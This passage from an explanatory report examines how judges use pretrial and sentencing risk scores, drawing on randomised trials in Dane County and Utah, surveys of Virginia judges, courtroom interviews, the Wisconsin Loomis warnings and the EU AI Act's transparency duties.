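The result for violent arrests is weaker evidence of the judge's skill than it seems. Only about 5% of people were arrested for a violent offence, so a rule that gave everyone a signature bond would be wrong in about 5% of cases, far less often than a judge who requires cash bail from a quarter of them. On this measure, the more lenient decision-maker will nearly always do better. The judge still does better than the PSA if a false positive is only 0.35 times as bad as a false negative, but a court that thinks a violent crime is ten times worse than unnecessary bail would get no clear answer. People may disagree about this ratio because the two errors harm different parties. In the lending example in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), a default hurts the bank, while a wrongful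 refusal hurts the applicant.

The difference in leniency also helps to reconcile this trial with Angelova and colleagues' finding that most judges did worse than a score when compared at each judge's own release rate. In Dane County, the recommendation was cash bail in 36% of cases and the judge required it in 25%, so the two differed in strictness as well as in which defendants they picked. A more lenient grid built on the same scores might have closed some or all of the gap.

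Ben-Michael and colleagues had earlier used the trial to look for better but equally transparent scoring and recommendation rules. In the later paper, they asked when the judge should see the PSA and when she should follow it. For new arrests, the best rule they found was to show the PSA, or to follow it, only when both six-point scores were fairly high and the violence flag was raised. This would have reduced the misclassification rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

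The researchers also tested Llama 3, an open-source language model, as a replacement for the judge. They gave it the PSA's inputs for each person and asked for a decision on cash bail. Its decisions were harsher than the judge's and produced many more false positives. The researchers had not trained it on Dane County cases, and its inputs did not include what the lawyers had said in court, so the result is weak evidence about what a purpose-built model could do.

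### Paper files in Utah

The Utah trial belongs to the same series of experiments and covered Davis, Utah, Weber and Morgan counties. In *Triage Score*, Imai and colleagues analysed 9,855 first arrests, five times as many as in the Dane County data. The trial randomised defendants rather than cases, so a person arrested twice stayed in the same group. It left out some people with records from other states because Utah's software couldn't convert those records into PSA inputs.

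Judges logged into an online system and made their first decision from the file while checking whether the police had good grounds for the arrest. In the car theft case, the man's lawyer could not have mentioned the hospital stay before that decision.

The published table gives each combination of decision and recommendation as a share of the whole group. In the group without reports, for example, 13.3% of people had a PSA recommendation of release and were released. Dividing instead by the number of people who got each recommendation is more useful, because it gives the share of those people whom the judges released.

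| Share released without cash bail | Judges without the PSA | Judges with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| PSA recommended release | 20% | 28% |
| PSA recommended something stricter | 15% | 16% |
| All cases | 18.3% | 23.6% |

The report raised the release rate by about five percentage points, far more than chance would explain in a trial this large. Nearly all the change came from people recommended for release under the PSA. The share of all cases in which judges required cash bail despite a recommendation of release fell from 52.7% to 46.1%.

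The PSA's recommendations were stricter than the judge's decisions in Dane County and much more lenient than the judges' decisions in Utah. In both places the report moved decisions towards its recommendation, so its effect on the number of people released depended on how strict the judges already were and how local officials had set the grid.

Utah's judges disagreed with the recommendation in 58% of cases without the report and 52% with it, about twice as often as the judge in Dane County. They also had less information beyond the score, because no lawyer spoke to them. Most of their disagreement was probably over how strict to be rather than facts the PSA had missed.

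Some of the judges' disagreement with the PSA may still have reflected useful knowledge. When judges did not see the PSA report, 9.8% of the people whom both the PSA and the judge favoured releasing were arrested again within two years, compared with 14.0% of those who got cash bail although the PSA recommended release. The judges seem to have noticed that the second group was riskier. But the PSA recommends release for people with several different scores, and the judges could have told them apart by age or criminal record, which the PSA already counts. Cash bail might also have caused some of the later arrests, for instance by making people lose their jobs.

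The trial gives clearer evidence of how the extra releases affected crime. Combining the published shares and arrest rates shows that about 16.3% of everyone in the group without reports was arrested again, compared with about 17.1% in the group with them. This 0.8-point difference could easily be due to chance. The PSA therefore led to more releases with no clear increase in arrests, though a small increase remains possible.

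### How the verdict depends on what a court values

Whether more releases and perhaps slightly more arrests are an improvement depends on how bad cash bail is. Imai and colleagues evaluated the Utah decisions under many different answers to that question. They assigned a cost to each combination of a decision and what the person would have done under either decision. An arrest after release costs 1, and the researchers varied three other numbers:

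- the cost of cash bail itself;
- the cost of an arrest that happens after cash bail;
- regret, an extra cost when the other decision would also have led to no arrest, or would have avoided one.

For example, suppose the loss is 0.3 for cash bail, 0.4 for an arrest after cash bail, and 0.5 for regret over not having released someone. The researchers scale down the regret over not having required cash bail in the same proportion as the loss from an arrest, so it is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2.

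| What the person would do | Cost of release | Cost of cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid arrest either way | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Be arrested only if released | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Be arrested either way | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Be arrested only after cash bail | 0 | 1.2 |

A risk score doesn't distinguish between people in the second and third rows, yet cash bail reduces the loss by 0.9 for the second row and only 0.3 for the third. A triage score would estimate how likely a person is to belong in each row. The researchers haven't built one for courts to use, but they show that the Utah data can be used to estimate the average loss from a set of decisions without knowing which row any particular person belongs in.

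The higher the penalty assigned to cash bail, the wider the range of other values for which judges did better with the PSA. This makes sense, because the report led Utah's judges to use less cash bail. Including a small amount of regret also favoured the PSA, because regret penalised unnecessary bail. At higher levels this advantage shrank, because regret also penalised releasing people whom bail would have kept out of trouble. For some combinations of values, it was unclear from the data whether judges did better with or without the report.

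Imai and colleagues then searched for the best decision rule under each set of values. They limited it to a tree of at most two yes-or-no questions in a row, so that people could read it. When the outcome was missed hearings and the level of regret was low, giving more weight to hearings missed after cash bail led to a best rule that used cash bail much less than the judges did. A rule based only on risk under release would not have shown this, because it ignores what people do after cash bail. A judge who could read every line of the PSA's tables would face the same limit, since the points don't measure whether bail works.

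### Turning arrest affidavits into data

The Utah researchers had access to all the material in front of the judge, which studies of judges normally lack. This included the officer's affidavit, a sworn account of the arrest that ran to a paragraph or two. The details of an assault that Rudin wants judges to consider would appear in the affidavit, not in the PSA's inputs.

The researchers needed the affidavits to compare people fairly. If judges require cash bail from people whose affidavits describe worse behaviour, and those people are also more likely to be arrested again, researchers who ignore the text will wrongly attribute the difference to cash bail. But almost every affidavit is unique, so researchers can't just compare people with identical affidavits.

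To deal with this, the researchers gave each affidavit to an open-source language model, told it to repeat the text word for word, and recorded the long list of numbers by which the model represented the text internally. They then trained another neural network to compress that list into a much shorter one that still helped to predict both the judge's decision and the person's later behaviour. They used the short list alongside the person's age, record and charges when they compared outcomes. They have to assume that the short list keeps everything in the affidavit that influenced both the decision and the outcome.

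In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's notation, the affidavit normally belongs to U, the case-specific facts that a tool lacks. Once a computer can turn it into numbers, it can become part of X, the recorded facts. How much a judge knows that a model doesn't therefore depends partly on what the court gives the model. In Utah, everything reached the judge in writing, so a model could in principle have used all of it, while in Dane County someone would first have had to transcribe the lawyers' statements.

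The researchers used the affidavits to make comparisons fair, which does not show whether affidavits would make risk scores better at predicting arrest. An affidavit also gives only the officer's side, and an officer describing a stolen car has no reason to mention a hospital stay a year earlier.

The short list of numbers is also hard to interpret because it has no labels. A judge couldn't tell whether one of the numbers reflected a weapon, an injury or the officer's writing style. If a score included these numbers, she wouldn't know which details of the affidavit it had already counted, so she could easily count them again. A court could avoid this by having a language model extract a few named facts, such as whether the victim was injured, and giving each one points in a published table. Clerks could check the extracted facts against the affidavit. This would lose some of the detail in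 the text, but the judge could still see what the score contains.

### The missing comparison with a black box

Both trials compared a readable score with no score, and neither tested a black-box score, so the results can't show whether judges use a score better when they can see how it works. If the PSA had greatly improved decisions, a secret formula that produced the same scores might have done so too. Its lack of a clear benefit in Dane County doesn't refute Rudin either, because judges might have done worse with a black box.

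The trials also tested the report as a whole, so any part of it could have changed a decision. Utah's judges might have released more people because the inputs reassured them, or because an official recommendation protected them from blame if something went wrong, as Albright suggests happened in Kentucky. The report lists the inputs but not the points for each, so a judge who wanted to compare their weights would have had to look up the points or remember them.

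Ben-Michael and colleagues note that their method works with more than two groups. A court could randomly give judges the full report in some cases, the same report with the points added in others, and only the scores and recommendation in the rest. The predictions would be identical in all three groups, so any difference in the decisions would come from what the judges could see. The trial would have to be large, because even with 5,000 cases in each group, about as many as in Utah, the margin of error on a difference in misclassification rates would be around three percentage points.

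## Surveys, courtroom observation and rules on what judges know about a score

A published points table helps a judge only if she knows what is in it, and the PSA report doesn't print the points. Surveys and interviews give some idea of how much judges know about the scores they see and whether they have time to use that knowledge.

### A public worksheet in Virginia

Virginia judges receive a worksheet, the Nonviolent Risk Assessment, when they sentence people for larceny, fraud or drug felonies. They should find its risk score easy to understand, because the state publishes the worksheet and the larceny version counts only age, gender, earlier felony convictions, earlier incarceration, and whether the person was already under legal restraint, such as probation. If the total is below a cut-off, the worksheet recommends an alternative to state prison, such as probation, treatment or a shorter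 stay in a local jail. The judge can ignore the recommendation.

The law professors Brandon Garrett and John Monahan studied how judges used a risk assessment worksheet in sentencing. *Assessing Risk* (2019) gives their figures for the 2016 fiscal year. Of 7,416 people with a completed worksheet, 46% scored as low-risk, but only 42% of those got an alternative sentence, compared with 23% of the people with higher scores. Among 99 judges, the share of low-risk people who got the recommended alternative ranged from 7% to 85%.

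To find out why judges differed so much, Garrett and Monahan posted a survey to all 161 of the state's circuit judges in late 2017, and 85 replied.

| What the survey asked | Approximate result |
|---|---|
| Should these sentences reflect the risk of a new crime as well as the seriousness of this one? | 80% said yes |
| How well do you know the worksheet? | 80% were familiar or very familiar with it |
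| How often do you consider its result? | half always or almost always, a third usually |
| Do you rely on the worksheet or on your experience? | half on both equally, a third mainly on experience |
| Are there enough local alternatives, such as drug treatment? | 75% said there were too few or almost none |

The 80% who called themselves familiar with the worksheet may not have known what was in it. The survey didn't ask judges to name the inputs, say which counted most, or give the reoffending rate for a low-risk person. Judges who never looked at the worksheet may also have been less likely to reply. *Risk and Resources* (Metz, Monahan and colleagues, 2019) reports follow-up interviews with 24 of the judges, some of whom knew nothing about the tool's purpose or the evidence for it.

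Their training may explain this. New judges in Virginia saw a 26-slide presentation in which two slides briefly explained what the worksheet was and said that following it was optional. They got no later training on it. But better training might not be enough. In the mid-Atlantic city that Angelova and colleagues studied, every judge was trained in the scoring system and had a full list of its factors, and most still did worse than the score.

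Some Virginia judges did look closely at the points. In an early version of the worksheet, an unemployed, unmarried man under 20 started with nine points, and one more point ruled out a recommendation for an alternative sentence. An evaluation by the National Center for State Courts found that judges and probation officers knew such men often reoffended, but thought they needed services more than anyone else. Reading the table helped these judges see that they disagreed with its purpose, but didn't give them a reason to change the prediction.

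Many other judges may have departed from the recommendation because they had nowhere to send people for treatment. Where treatment was scarcest, 44% of the sentences studied were alternatives without jail, compared with 71% where it was most plentiful. (These figures presumably cover only people who got an alternative, since just 42% of low-risk people did.) A judge who sends a low-risk person to prison because the county has no drug programme is not acting on a fact about that person that the score missed.

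The sentencing commission had no completed worksheet for about 1,000 eligible cases. These cases were more likely than the others to have a written plea agreement and sentencing papers prepared by a prosecutor. Lawyers may have settled some of the sentences before a judge could combine the score with her own knowledge.

### Five minutes for each case

*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) is a study of how bail judges use scores. Esthappan, a sociologist, interviewed 27 of the 61 judges who handled pretrial hearings in four large urban courts in different parts of the United States, and watched 50 hours of hearings in the Midwestern court. Esthappan also interviewed 17 prosecutors, 18 public defenders and 11 pretrial officers, who prepare the scores, but the published findings come from the interviews with judges and the courtroom visits.

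Court staff, lawyers and judges said that hearings lasted between 30 seconds and 15 minutes, most often five minutes. One judge said she received the reports as the clerk called each case. Another, whom Esthappan calls Judge Brown, said that when he saw a high score he looked for the reasons behind it, to decide whether he agreed. This is how Rudin hopes judges will use a readable model. But he also said the score was most useful when he was in a hurry, which is when he had least time to check it. He said he could then open the file, go straight to the number and guess what the prosecutor would ask for.

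A second judge paid attention only to very high and very low scores. In one county, judges hardly knew the pretrial officers and were more sceptical of the scores than judges elsewhere. This suggests that some judges decide whether to trust a score based on who prepared it, which they can do without understanding the formula.

The four courts used different tools, all of which counted age, charges and criminal record. Three also counted alcohol or drug use and education or employment, two counted home and family life, and one counted attitudes. A defendant's steady job was therefore left out of the score in one court but may already have been part of it in the other three.

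A judge whom Esthappan calls Judge Garcia knew some of the factors her tool left out, including weapons and victims. In one hearing, a public defender asked her to release his client because the client had a low score. The man was accused of a felony battery involving a gun with an extended magazine. She interrupted and ordered the man detained, saying the charge outweighed the score. As in Rudin's example of a brutal assault, she was right that the score ignored the weapon, but she still had to guess how much it mattered.

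The same judge described disregarding a high score for a 62-year-old man charged with possessing a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine, because the score came from his long criminal record. She may have been right that old convictions predict little about a man of 62. But the tool also counted age, so it may already have lowered his score for being older. She would need to know the tool's weights to tell by how much.

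Pretrial and probation officers can make double counting harder to spot. Esthappan cites research in which officers adjusted the answers on a risk form until the result matched their own view of the person. If an officer rates a man's attitude generously because he seems sincere, and the judge then lowers her estimate of his risk because he seems sincere to her too, they have counted the same impression twice. The judge could not discover this from the points table, because the problem is in the officer's answers. The PSA is less prone to this problem because it uses court records rather than interviews.

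Judges also used scores to defend decisions they had already made. One admitted citing the score when he released someone whom a victim wanted locked up. In the hearings Esthappan watched, judges often began by saying that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions, then said "despite" the score when they departed from it. Esthappan concludes that judges invoked scores selectively, when doing so helped protect them from criticism, and that this often helped justify harsh decisions.

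In a national survey by DeMichele and colleagues, 63% of judges said they always or often agreed with pretrial scores, and 79% said their decisions were always or often consistent with the recommendations. Like the interviews, these answers are useful evidence of judges' habits, what they think a score contains and how they explain themselves, but they can't show whether the scores improved decisions. A judge who says she ignores the score may or may not be one of the few who predict better than it does.

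### Reading the scale itself

Even a judge who knows all the inputs may misunderstand the score. Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and non-profit groups, warns that people naturally assume the levels on a scale divide the range from 0% to 100% equally. The top level of a five-point scale would mean to them a risk of at least 80%. But on the scale used in US federal courts before trial, only 35% of people at the top level missed court or were arrested again.

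The man in the car theft case scored 5 out of 6 for a new arrest on the PSA. A judge who assumed that the six levels divided the range from 0% to 100% equally would put his risk between 67% and 83%, but the rate for that score in the development data was 48%. Because she started far too high, her final estimate would be too high even if she adjusted correctly for his stay in hospital. Printing the rate beside the score would correct her starting point without publishing the formula.

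The coalition wants judges to understand how each input affects a score but disagrees with Rudin about how to achieve this. It says a tool with many inputs could use a complex model and provide a separate, approximate explanation. Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanations would apply to such an explanation.

### The warnings Wisconsin requires

Courts have also made rules about what to tell judges about risk scores. The best-known come from the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Loomis had pleaded guilty to two charges, and his pre-sentence report included COMPAS charts rating him high-risk on all three scales. The trial judge mentioned the risk assessment when he refused probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the formula's accuracy because it was secret. According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, a summary of the case, the state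 replied that he had seen his scores and the answers behind them, and could dispute any that were wrong.

The court ruled against Loomis but ordered that every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score carry these warnings:

- the company treats the formula as a trade secret, so the court can't learn how it weighs the factors;
- the scores use data about groups, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual;
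- some studies have questioned whether the scores classify too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- the tool compares people with a national sample, and no one has yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
- the developers designed it to help the corrections department with treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The court also ruled that judges may consider the score when deciding whether someone could safely stay in the community, but it can't be the deciding factor. They must not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and they must give other reasons that independently support the sentence.

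These limits are hard to apply. The trial judge in the Loomis case said he would have given the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted that he had used it only to corroborate his view. But a score can improve a decision only by changing it, and then it has done more than corroborate. Rudin and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, that judges start from the score and adjust for what they know about the case.

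The warnings would not help a judge much with that adjustment either. A judge who sees a COMPAS score of 8 out of 10 learns from them that the score may be too high for a minority defendant, and that it may be too high or too low for anyone in Wisconsin. She doesn't learn how large these errors might be. She also doesn't learn that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, which would be more useful to know than all five warnings.

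An unsigned comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *State v. Loomis* (2017), argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges properly sceptical, because the warnings didn't indicate how strong the criticisms were and judges were poorly equipped to evaluate the tool. Justice Abrahamson had a similar concern in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. She agreed with the ruling but wrote that judges should set out a meaningful process of reasoning on the record when they consider a risk tool. She added that the Supreme Court's lack of understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case.

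Christoph Engel and Nina Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021). They gave 50 past cases to 878 Americans who had served on juries or had other jury experience. The warnings changed people's risk estimates and confidence, but not their bail decisions. People also got no better at identifying defendants who went on to reoffend. Rewriting the warnings in plain language or telling people that the predictions were not very accurate made essentially no difference.

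The participants were not judges, and they were deciding bail rather than sentences. Still, we would expect this result if a warning makes people doubt a number without helping them correct it. A list of the algorithm's inputs did help people in the sales experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, and Wisconsin could require one alongside the warnings.

### Written reasons for an override

Some courts require judges to explain in writing why they departed from a recommendation, which in theory makes them identify a fact not reflected in the score. In 2013, Kentucky's Supreme Court ordered judges to give written reasons if they required cash bail from people with low or moderate PSA scores. Garrett and Monahan report that some judges simply wrote "flight risk" or "danger". The PSA already estimates both risks, so these reasons add no new fact.

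Virginia's judges did not have to explain why they refused a low-risk person an alternative sentence. In the survey, six in ten thought that requiring an explanation would lead judges to give low-risk people more alternative sentences, but two-thirds opposed the idea. One complained that it would take three to ten minutes per sentencing and slow the courts down. Judging by the state's own figures, the burden would probably be small. Judges refused an alternative to nearly 2,000 low-risk people in the year studied, or about 12 for each of the 161 judges. At three to ten minutes each, explaining those refusals would take each judge between about 40 minutes and two hours a year.

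The burden would be much greater at bail hearings, where ten minutes is twice the usual length. In a case about Harris County, Texas, a federal appeals court agreed that the county's bail system was unconstitutional but thought that making judges write out their reasons would be too burdensome.

Garrett and Monahan suggest an on-screen menu of common reasons. A judge could choose, for example, that the person's risk is higher than the score, that no suitable programme exists nearby, or that the person seems unlikely to respond to treatment. This would help distinguish disagreements about risk from shortages of treatment, which look identical in sentencing records. If a judge chose the first reason, the form could also include a field for the fact that raised the risk and show whether the score already counted it. This would take seconds and catch the simplest double counting before the decision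 became final.

Esthappan's interviews are grounds for some caution about the answers. A judge who cites a score to deflect a victim's anger might also give whichever reason for an override is easiest to defend. Written reasons show how judges justify their overrides, which may differ from what persuaded them.

### What the European Union will require

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Its high-risk category includes other systems that law enforcement authorities use to assess the risk of reoffending, as well as systems that help judges interpret facts and apply the law to them. A court's risk score would probably fall into one of these groups. The Act doesn't bind American courts.

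Article 13 requires the maker of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and, where appropriate, the input data it needs. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for over-reliance on it, and disregard or reverse its output. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Two slides of training would probably not meet that requirement. A person seriously affected by a decision can also ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

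None of this clearly requires a formula that a judge can read. A vendor might argue that a list of inputs, accuracy figures and a post-hoc explanation are enough to interpret a secret score. Rudin would disagree, and the wording of Article 13 allows both views.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as policing and justice, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

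The Act's duties may not apply to some readable scores. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover systems that only follow rules written entirely by people. A points table like the PSA is a borderline case, because researchers derived the points from data but a clerk can add them up by hand. If such tables fall outside the definition, the Act won't require courts to teach judges what the points mean.
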